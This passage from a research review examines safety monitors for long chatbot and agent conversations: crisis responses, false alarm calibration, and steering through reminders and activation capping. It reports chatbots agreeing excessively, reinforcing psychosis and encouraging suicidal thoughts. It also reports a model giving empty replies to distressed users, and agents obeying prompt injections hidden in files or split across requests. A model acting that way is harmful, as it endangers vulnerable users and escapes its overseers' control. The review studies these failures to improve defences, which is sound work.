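A monitor that detects distress is useful only if the response changes. Rein and colleagues tested how models respond to distress, using 718 simulated conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Some conversations had one user message, and nearly all the others had three. The clinicians revised criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply recognises the distress, calms the situation and gives suitable sources of help. Three language models then judged the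 final replies of 25 models against these criteria.

The models often recognised a crisis without responding fully. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognition, it missed at least one criterion for sources of help, such as naming the crisis service that the clinicians had specified. Even the best model missed at least one of these criteria in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

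Most of these conversations did include a referral, although Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, presented the result as a frequent failure to refer users to resources. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. The remaining 5.5% contained no route, which would be about 2% of all recognised crises. Some of the others were counted as incomplete because the model had mentioned a source of help earlier and did not repeat it in the final reply, the only one assessed.

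A safety filter can also react to the wrong sign of distress. One model returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have scored the empty replies as safe.

These conversations are too short to measure gradual drift, so Rein and colleagues added 20 longer ones, each with about 40 turns, in which testers tried to draw Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite into unsafe behaviour. Eighteen contained at least one violation. Excessive agreement was the most common, occurring in 15 conversations, while ten involved emotional dependency and ten reinforced psychosis. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they do not show where the first failure occurred. Because the testers were trying to provoke violations, the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

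Other tests suggest that models have improved most when the danger is obvious. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users who were clearly in crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic found similar weaknesses when risks were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

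The models do worst in the ambiguous period before a user openly describes a crisis. A warning would be most useful then, because little is left to predict once the user has described it.

### Grounding without a detector

If the turning point is so hard to find, an operator could intervene on a schedule instead. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried this in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, using 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. They ran each user under three policies: periodic grounding prompts, a safety-minded role given to the model once, and no intervention.

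Two language models rated how far the chatbot had confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Periodic grounding and the one-time role differed by 0.03 points, well within the margin of error.

The one-time role may therefore work about as well as repeated grounding over 12 turns, although a pilot with 27 conversations could easily miss a small difference. The pilot also cannot show whether a single instruction would still have an effect after 300 hours. Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before the judges read the conversations, but a simple classifier could still identify the policy from the chatbot's text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the judges may have reacted partly to style.

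### Safeguards over long chats and several sessions

Nolan notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its safety features can degrade during long chats. One simple response is to suggest that users take a break. Safety researchers at OpenAI had this idea after a study of heavy users conducted with MIT, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected, according to an article republished by MIT Media Lab. OpenAI has since told Nolan that ChatGPT encourages breaks during long sessions.

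Adler also proposes nudging users to end long chats and start new ones. The model's earlier replies no longer influence it in a new chat, but if the monitor also restarts, it loses the evidence it has gathered. Suppose a user opens a new chat every evening, and each chat adds 0.9 to a CUSUM total with a threshold of 2.5. A monitor that carries the total over raises an alarm on the third evening, while one that resets it for each chat never does.

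Real cases can develop over a long period. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a review of 17 press accounts of psychosis linked to chatbots, and some of the cases began with ordinary practical use. Morrin et al. (2026) argue that tests should reflect how mental-health risk develops over time. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) uses a language model to look for signs of one-sided attachment. The model sometimes found them in the user's first message, but Claude wrote all 30 dialogues. This early detection may not carry over to real users, because a simulated user whose role is to become attached may show it much sooner than a real person who starts by asking for help with a cover letter.

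OpenAI's most concrete step towards detection across sessions is the safety summary, a note that gives the model safety-related context from earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that in tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. If these are relative gains, the 39% could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

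The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here than in most summaries because a mistake can affect the user's later chats. For example, if a summary attributes a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist, the model may treat later requests for help with the plot as signs of a crisis.

### Privacy and culture

For some people, a chatbot is the only place where signs of danger appear. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. This is a strong argument for monitoring. But people may confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody else is reading, and some might stop if they knew somebody was.

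Human review also has practical limits. OpenAI sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages, and a worker who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Researchers at Stanford suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats, since many of the people whose logs they studied had repeated crises while talking to the chatbot. Crisis responders would be better qualified, but they would still be reading users' private conversations.

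An operator can store less by keeping only a CUSUM score between sessions, which is one number per user, instead of a safety summary that describes the person's troubles. The score would be less damaging if it leaked, although it would still be sensitive health information. It would also be much less useful to the model or a reviewer, because it does not record what the user said.

Cultural differences make the scores less reliable. The conversations from Rein and colleagues are all in English and assume American crisis services. Some people describe distress as headaches or exhaustion, or express it in religious terms. A monitor trained on English-language talk about feelings may miss it.

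The 17 cases included people who believed they were having a spiritual awakening, so a classifier trained on similar cases might also flag ordinary religious conversation. Psychiatrists consider what is normal in a person's community before calling a belief a delusion, but a chatbot's operator often does not know which community a user belongs to. Comparing a user's conversations with their earlier ones would avoid some false alarms, but the operator would have to keep a longer and more revealing record of each person.

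## What does a false alarm cost, and how can the rate be held down?

Most conversations never drift into harm, so a monitor can have a low false alarm rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations go wrong and a monitor catches 900 of them. The share of its alarms that are correct depends mostly on how often it flags the other 999,000.

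| False alarm rate per conversation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 900 | 79,920 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

In their own tests, SafeDream had a false alarm rate of 7.9% per conversation and RECAST had a rate of 12.3%. The harmless test conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use, but they would have to be much lower for most alarms to be correct. Catching more harmful conversations would barely raise the share of correct alarms. If the monitor with the 8% rate caught all 1,000, that share would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

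### From turns to conversations

A monitor that scores every turn has many chances to make a mistake. If it flags a share p of harmless turns and its errors are independent, the share of harmless n-turn conversations that it flags at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per turn, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-turn conversation is about 18%. To keep that chance at 0.1%, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 200,000 turns.

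Errors within a conversation are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without assuming independence, the rate per conversation can lie anywhere between p and n × p, here 0.1% and 20%. It is lowest when the same few conversations trigger the monitor at every turn, and highest when no conversation triggers it twice. A chat about a crime novel probably triggers the monitor repeatedly, while most chats never do, so the real rate is probably below 18%. To measure it, an operator has to count flagged conversations instead of flagged turns.

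### How rare are the cases worth catching?

The best public figures on mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below applies its percentages to one billion weekly users, on the assumption that the 2025 percentages still hold. ChatGPT had passed one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

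| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of users would add 500,000 people to each count. The company compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

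The shares in the table also include conversations that went well, since someone can mention suicidal thoughts and get a good reply. The base rate for a monitor that looks for harmful drift is therefore probably lower than these shares, perhaps much lower. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies had fallen by 65% to 80%, but did not give the share of ordinary replies that were still unsatisfactory.

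People also have more than one conversation a week. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of users with suicidal intent and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per conversation. If everyone had one conversation a week, about 57% of the users it flagged would really have such intent. If everyone had ten and the errors were independent, the monitor would flag about 1% of users without suicidal intent at least once, and the share of flagged users who really had it would drop to 12%.

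### Calibrating the threshold

An operator can choose the threshold to keep the false alarm rate per conversation below a set limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a family of statistical methods called risk control. They define the false alarm risk of a threshold λ over the whole conversation:

R(λ) = P(the score crosses λ at any turn, given that the conversation is harmless)

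This definition counts a conversation only once, even if it has 200 chances of a false alarm, so it already accounts for the risk building up over turns. To estimate that risk, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled conversations that were not used to train the monitor. For each harmless conversation, only the highest risk score matters, because the alarm goes off if that score is above the threshold.

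The simpler version, conformal risk control, picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (harmless conversations in the set + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the set contains 20 harmless conversations, whose highest scores are 0.81, 0.64, 0.58 and 17 lower values. Two false alarms among 20 conversations would be exactly 10%, but the rule gives (2 + 1)/21, or 14.3%, which is too high. One false alarm gives 2/21, or 9.5%. The operator therefore sets the threshold at 0.64, so that only the conversation that reached 0.81 triggers an alarm.

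The added ones account for the next conversation. If it comes from the same population as the other 20, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The conversation triggers a false alarm only if that score takes one of the top two places, which has probability 2/21.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. If a particular set happens to contain unusually tame conversations, the threshold will be too low. In the example, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% is about 39%. The high-probability version fixes this by requiring an upper confidence bound on the rate, not just the corrected average, to stay below the limit. The operator can then be, say, 95% confident that the chosen threshold keeps the rate below the limit, but the threshold will be stricter and require more data.

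The following table gives the smallest number of harmless conversations each version needs to set a threshold. The last column uses a formula from Gao.

| Limit on false alarms per conversation | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With these minimum numbers, the threshold has to equal the highest score in the set, which may be too strict to catch much. One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold for either 5% or 10%.

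Low limits also require very accurate labels. If somebody mislabels one harmful conversation in the set of 2,995 as harmless, the threshold cannot go below that conversation's score, and the monitor will miss others like it. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in mental health. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable.

### One threshold or a sequential test?

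Schirmer and colleagues compared their fixed thresholds with e-valuator, a more complicated method that tests the whole history of scores. At each step, it estimates how much more likely that history is in an unsafe conversation than in a safe one. To limit false alarms to 5%, one version raises an alarm when the history is 20 times as likely in an unsafe conversation, because a safe conversation would reach that ratio at most 5% of the time if the estimates were exact. But each step needs its own trained estimator, and the estimates are never exact. In a test on mathematical solutions by a Mistral model, this version exceeded both the 5% and the 10% limit on false alarms.

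The fixed thresholds did about as well overall. In conversations where people had tried to make a model misbehave, all the monitors stayed within their false alarm limits. A second version of e-valuator caught the largest number of harmful conversations, but the fixed thresholds raised their alarms earlier. Part of this lead may come from Schirmer and colleagues averaging delay only over the cases each monitor caught, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches difficult cases late.

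The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. In those conversations, the monitors used scores from Llama Guard and caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. On single replies, they used scores from a model trained to spot harmful text as it appears and caught nearly all the harmful ones. In the mathematics test, at a false alarm rate of around 30% per solution, a specialised checker caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the model's own token probabilities, which take little extra compute, caught about half.

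Calibration therefore controls how often a monitor flags harmless conversations, but it cannot make a weak monitor catch more harmful ones. An operator can instead use the same method to limit missed cases, but must then accept however many false alarms result. The lowest false alarm limit that Schirmer and colleagues list is 5%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of alarms in the example with a million conversations would be correct.

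### When real traffic is different

The guarantees assume that the calibration conversations are like the ones the monitor will see in use. Gao tested the monitor on new tasks, using an agent that reads web pages and messages containing hidden instructions. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%, the rate was 18.7% for an activation probe and 20.0% when the probe was combined with other scores. Gao counted a task as a false alarm if any of up to ten safe attempts triggered the monitor. If the tasks did not really differ, the chance of so large an excess was about 0.2%. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases when the false alarm limit was set to 5%.

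A badly chosen calibration set can make a monitor useless. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tuned a threshold on a data set in which every gradual attack had three turns and every other conversation had one. Their score depends largely on how far a conversation has moved from its first message, so the one-turn conversations scored almost zero and a threshold of 0.018 was enough to separate them from the attacks. With that threshold, the monitor flagged all 120 ordinary chats they tried, since people often change the subject.

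Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from ordinary chats instead. When they did this with 1,000 public chats and a false alarm limit of 5% per conversation, one version of their monitor caught 64% of the attacks in their artificial test set, and another caught all of them. The perfect result looks fragile because that version flagged none of the ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.492 but all of them at 0.476. An update to the chatbot or the monitor that raised every score by 0.02 could make it flag every ordinary chat.

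A threshold can also miss too many attacks. One that caught 90% of the artificial attacks caught only 21% of attacks written by people, with a false alarm rate of 1.8% per conversation. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the monitor was working well.

Even if the overall rate is right, some groups of users may get far more false alarms than others. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem for agents by giving each type of field in their tool calls its own risk limit and threshold, and pooling types that have too few examples. A chatbot's operator could do the same for fiction, security work and medical questions, but would need a calibration set for each.

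When traffic keeps changing, the threshold has to change with it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which adjusts a system's caution in response to its errors. This controls the long-run average risk without assuming the traffic stays the same. But to use this method, an operator would have to find out which alarms were false, and an acceptable average over a year can still include some very bad weeks.

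### Who pays for a false alarm?

The most visible harm from a false alarm is interrupted work. *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes complaints from several ChatGPT users in November 2026 that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts. Some had received no warning and lost access to notes, diaries and work material. One user belonged to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI had published no general explanation. One user was told that the account seemed to be linked to another that had been closed earlier, which the user denied. The deactivations may therefore have had nothing to do with what people wrote, but they show how much harm a mistaken account closure can do.

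Researchers and writers are likely to be flagged by mistake repeatedly, because their work resembles what the monitor is built to detect. A false alarm rate of 1% per conversation could mean that everyone is wrongly flagged once in a hundred chats, or that a few security researchers are wrongly flagged every day. Strict rules for everybody avoid having to guess who is dangerous, but they also restrict people with good reasons to ask, such as historians and journalists researching past mass attacks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about such attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking.

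A person in distress may experience a refusal as rejection and stop confiding in anyone. In tests by Rein and colleagues, one model gave empty replies to agitated users, which shows that systems can shut such people out. But the users were simulated, so the tests do not show how real people would react. Few studies seem to have measured this harm directly.

The time reviewers spend checking alarms is easier to estimate. If each check takes three minutes, the monitor with the 8% false alarm rate creates about 4,000 hours of work per million conversations, compared with 95 hours at 0.1%. ChatGPT handles far more than a million conversations, and the small review team that Pulitzer Center describes already could not keep up.

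Too many false alarms can also make reviewers less careful. Hospitals have long struggled with alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear constant false alarms from bedside monitors may respond slowly to a real one. Chat reviewers seem likely to have the same problem. At an 8% false alarm rate, they would see about 89 false alarms for every correct one. If they dismissed a fifth of the correct ones out of habit, the share of harmful cases caught would fall from 90% to 72%.

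Researchers who study monitors usually count false alarms without estimating what they cost. Gao, for example, says the costs of review and blocking remain unmeasured. An operator still has to estimate them to set a sensible threshold.

### When is it worth intervening?

An intervention is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

probability of harm × harm averted > cost of intervening

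The harm averted is how much the intervention reduces the harm in a conversation that would otherwise go wrong. Dividing the cost by the harm averted gives the lowest probability at which the intervention is justified. The table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost | Harm averted | Justified above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful reply | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
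| Question about the user's purpose | 5 | 3,000 | 0.17% |
| Ending the conversation | 300 | 5,000 | 6% |
| Notifying the police | 5,000 | 8,000 | 63% |

For an average alarm, the probability of harm is the share of alarms that are correct. At a false alarm rate of 8% per conversation, that share is 1.1%. That justifies a careful reply or a question, but ending the conversation would do more harm than good. If the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the share is 47%, which justifies ending the conversation but not calling the police.

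The best threshold therefore depends on what happens after the alarm. Suppose an operator can choose between a low threshold, which catches 90% of harmful conversations with a false alarm rate of 8% per conversation, and a high threshold, which catches 60% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The next table shows the total harm averted minus total cost for a million conversations, of which 1,000 would go wrong.

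| Response to every alarm | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the user's purpose | +2.3 million | +1.8 million |
| Ending the conversation | −19.7 million | +2.5 million |

The low threshold is better if the system only asks a question, because catching 300 more harmful conversations is worth about 79,000 unnecessary questions. The same threshold is much too low if the system ends every flagged conversation, because it would end the harmless ones too. An operator can use both thresholds, so that the system asks a question at the low one and responds more harshly at the high one. In the pensioner conversation, the system could ask at turn 4 why readers should not check with their branch, which a real bank employee could answer in a few seconds.

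The rule requires a real probability, and a monitor's score is too high if harmful conversations were overrepresented in its training data. If half the training conversations were harmful but only one in 1,000 goes wrong in actual use, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of about 2%. An operator who treated the score as a probability would call the police over cases that justify only a question.

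OpenAI's policies broadly follow this pattern. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT is supposed to become more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement for the third quarter of 2026, but gave no breakdown.

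Some evidence suggests that gentle responses do little harm. When OpenAI tested the safety summaries that carry warning signs over from earlier chats, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But this was an internal test of ordinary conversations, so it may not reflect the experience of a novelist whose summary wrongly mentions suicidal thoughts.

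A second check before any serious response can remove many false alarms, as can waiting to see whether a conversation recovers. OpenAI's Japanese announcement *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) describes a feature that can alert a friend or relative chosen by the user, after automated systems and trained reviewers have both assessed the risk of self-harm. If the first monitor raises many false alarms, the second check has to be very accurate. To cut a false alarm rate of 8% per conversation to 0.1%, reviewers would have to recognise 79 out of every 80 false alarms, without dismissing many real ones.

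A higher threshold for alerts reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. In a test by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 450 prompts about teenage safety led to only two alerts to parents, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings, and the count alone doesn't show how many prompts deserved an alert. If many did, the system avoided false alarms mainly by sending few alerts at all.

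## Can the conversation be steered back while it continues?

After an alarm, the operator can steer the conversation instead of ending it, by changing the model's next replies while the user carries on. The operator can either add text to the model's input, such as an instruction the user can't see, or change the model's activations as it writes.

To steer a conversation back, the operator has to overcome the conversation so far, because models tend to continue as they began. Anthropic tested how hard this is by having several Claude models continue real chats that older Claude models had started. In chats about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. In chats where Claude might have been too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Some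 of these chats may have needed little correction, because Anthropic did not select them for bad replies. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because its training emphasized pushing back, which users sometimes find excessive. These models date from 2025, but the results suggest that excessive agreement is harder to reverse than a poor response to a crisis.

### A monitor that writes private advice

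Guo and colleagues measured how much more harm models do when a request is spread over several turns, and built a monitor called TrajSafe to prevent that harm. After each user message, a small language model reads the conversation and either does nothing or writes feedback for the assistant. The feedback reaches the assistant as an instruction, and the user sees only the assistant's reply.

The monitor can choose from eleven interventions. The mildest adds a caution to a normal answer. Others have the assistant ask about the user's role or purpose, leave out operational details, or suggest a safer goal. The strongest is a plain refusal.

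Guo and colleagues first trained the monitor on examples of each intervention. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. At every turn of a simulated conversation, the monitor wrote two alternative pieces of feedback, and the conversation continued separately from each. This showed which advice led to better outcomes. The reward for a whole conversation was

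reward = 0.5 × (1 − harm) + 0.5 × calibration

Harm is a classifier's score between 0 and 1. Calibration depends on whether the simulated user had a harmful goal, which the monitor has to infer from the conversation:

- If the goal is harmless, calibration is 1 when the monitor never intervenes. Otherwise it is 0.3 times the share of turns without feedback.
- If the goal is harmful, calibration is 0 when the monitor never intervenes and 1 when it intervenes once or twice. Each further intervention costs 0.3, down to a minimum of 0.

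The table shows the reward for some five-turn conversations, assuming a harm score of 0.1 in each.

| User's goal | Turns with feedback | Calibration | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Harmful | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Harmful | 4 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The reward depends on the number of interventions but not on their timing, so early feedback earns a higher reward only if it leads to a less harmful conversation. A polite question to a harmless user also counts as a mistake, although such questions do little harm.

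Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on 132 harmful goals and 146 harmless ones that looked risky. They compared it with standard safety filters, which read the same history and added a fixed warning to the assistant's instructions when they detected harm. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant.

| Defence | Harmful conversations with a harmful reply | Harmless conversations with a refusal | Harmless turns with an intervention |
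|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | – |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, reading user messages | 29.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% |
| Monitor without any training | 54.5% | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| TrajSafe before reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 15.1% | 22.6% |
| TrajSafe | 9.8% | 11.6% | 5.4% |

With TrajSafe, harmful replies fell from 42.4% to 0.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 14.4% to 0.8% for GPT-5-mini. Refusals in harmless conversations rose by 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively. On Llama, TrajSafe intervened in 40% of turns in harmful conversations, while GPT-oss-safeguard intervened in 76%, so TrajSafe did not succeed by intervening more often. Its advice may have been better than a fixed warning, or better timed, but the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

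The low intervention rate is per turn. If interventions were independent across turns, about two thirds of harmless twenty-turn conversations on similarly sensitive subjects would get at least one. Many interventions would change little, but some would make the assistant less useful. On a general knowledge test, for example, the monitor mistook a medical exam question for a real consultation and had the assistant recommend a specialist instead of answering. TrajSafe also lengthened the average turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds.

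One of the test conversations is the best example of steering. A parent asks for help hiding spyware on their 16-year-old son's phone, and the monitor has the assistant refuse and suggest open alternatives. When the parent then asks about ordinary parental controls, the monitor does not intervene. It intervenes again when the parent goes back to asking about secretly intercepting messages. Finally, the parent asks how to discuss online safety with the son and which monitoring apps he could agree to, and the assistant answers both questions normally.

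However, both of the parent's flagged messages were openly about secret surveillance, so a filter that reads one message at a time might have caught them too. The users were also simulated. TrajSafe still cut the share of harmful conversations with Llama from 73.1% to 15.4% on harmful tasks from an unrelated collection. Guo and colleagues did not test it against attackers who had learned how it responds.

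### A reminder after the alarm

DART, the monitor that adds up changes in an agent's activations, intervenes only after an alarm. It sends the agent a reminder that quotes the most suspicious text, with an instruction not to carry out that step or the wider task. The agent then reconsiders its next action.

Wang and colleagues tested these reminders on the same six models as the detector. When attackers had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, DART detected every attack, but the reminders reduced the attacks' success rate only from 84% to 25%. No attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 24B, while about half still succeeded against Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The share of harmless runs completed without a refusal fell from 93% to 85%, because false alarms also triggered reminders.

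When attackers hid a few harmful instructions among ordinary files and web pages, the attacks' success rate fell from 97% to 52%, with no loss in harmless runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to ineffective reminders, but missed attacks seem to explain nearly half of them. DART detected about 75% of these attacks on average. If the missed 25% succeeded at the original 97% rate, they account for 24 of the 52 percentage points. The other 28 points would then come from detected attacks, about 37% of which succeeded despite the reminder.

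These figures also depend on a crude definition of a successful attack. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the agent's final reply was not a refusal, so an attack would count as successful even if the agent ignored the hidden instruction and properly finished the user's task.

Targeted reminders did better than permanent guidance. ToolShield, which keeps general safety advice in the agent's instructions throughout, reduced the success rate of split-up attacks from 84% to 55%, though slightly more of its harmless runs had no refusal (91%).

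A reminder can also make things worse. In one small test with Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded in 5 of 15 runs without a reminder and in 13 of 15 with one. A weak model may read the quoted text as another instruction to follow. Replacing the suspicious text with a note that the system had withheld it was more reliable. Attacks then succeeded at most 9% of the time for every model, but agents usually completed fewer of their legitimate tasks. Withholding also makes little sense when the suspicious text is the user's own request.

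### Claude's long-conversation reminders

A system can also send a reminder without any sign of trouble. In 2025, Anthropic's chat application inserted a hidden instruction, known as the long-conversation reminder, into chats with Claude once they became long. *Injection Attempts*, a page that documents leaked Claude instructions, lists it among six kinds of reminder that Anthropic can send when a message triggers a classifier or another condition is met.

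Many users disliked it. According to UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, it told Claude to stop calling users' ideas valuable, look for flaws in them and watch for symptoms of mental illness. Users could read these instructions in the log of Claude's reasoning, which the article calls "dehumanizing surveillance". The article is strongly partisan, but its complaint is easy to understand, because people who had worked with a warm, enthusiastic assistant for hours suddenly got a colder one and could see it checking them for psychosis.

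The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* also criticizes inserting text into long or flagged chats. When asked about the practice, Claude mostly answered that it would not work and would damage trust. The post argues that an operator who is too suspicious to continue should end the chat instead. It similarly criticizes instructions that came with Claude's memory feature, which listed remarks such as "talking to you helps" as signs of dependence.

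Reminders triggered only by conversation length require no detector, but nearly all of them go to people who do not need them, and they can arrive long after the turning point. The exchange between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT was long, but length did not predict undesirable replies in the logs that Johnson and Huo analysed.

Anthropic does not seem to have announced a replacement, but some of the reminder's content now appears in Claude's permanent instructions. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* quotes leaked instructions for every Claude Opus 4.6 chat. They tell the model to share its concerns openly if a user shows signs of mania or psychosis, and not to reinforce the beliefs involved. The post, written in the first person as if by Claude, suggests that the long-conversation reminder still exists but appears only under specific conditions.

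In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a test feature that lets developers limit an instruction to the current turn. This keeps repeated reminders from piling up in the model's input, where they could influence replies long after they were needed.

### Keeping activations within a normal range

Lu and colleagues steer without adding any words. Their method, activation capping, limits how far a model can move from its usual character along the Assistant Axis. At a given layer, it changes the activations h as follows:

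new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position h · v is at or above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2. A token with h = (5, −5) has a position of 3 − 4 = −1, which is 3 below the limit. The formula adds 3 × v, or (1.8, 2.4), so the new activations are (6.8, −2.6). Their position is 4.08 − 2.08 = 2, as required. The activations move only along the axis, so their component perpendicular to it stays the same. A token with h = (4, 3) has a position of 4.8, which is above the limit, so the formula doesn't change it.

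Changing one layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The best limit was close to the average position of the model's normal replies. Capping runs on every token, whether or not drift has been detected, so a limit that high probably also adjusts many ordinary tokens slightly.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no measured loss in following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. This is a relative reduction, so a model that gave harmful replies to 80% of such prompts would still do so for about 32%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so the results may look better than they would on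 new prompts.

The evidence for long conversations consists of a few case studies. Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from each conversation with capping on. In one, a user believed they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. With capping, it answered more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In the conversation where Llama had encouraged suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognized them as signs of serious distress.

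A replay cannot show how a real person would have reacted to the new replies. The models were also open, moderately sized models that do not reason before answering. Capping might make a model worse at playing a character for a novelist, which none of the four capability tests measured. Capping would also probably do little about the pensioner conversation, because a model can write the forty messages in its normal helpful voice.

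Wang and colleagues compared reminding the model of its task with changing its activations, using cases in which an agent had obeyed a hidden instruction. They counted a success if the agent dropped the attacker's action and kept working on the user's task. For Qwen3-14B, a one-line reminder succeeded in 52% of cases. Changing the activations succeeded in 68% with the best settings, but in only about 5% when they applied the same strength outside the middle layers. They still preferred the reminder, partly because it leaves a record in the transcript that a person can check.

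### Noticing a problem is not correcting it

The reminder experiments show that a system can detect an attack and still fail to stop it. The same can happen within a single model. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering. The documents, some of them misleading, accumulated over four turns. In the third turn, the user asked the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence, and in the fourth, the user asked what to do.

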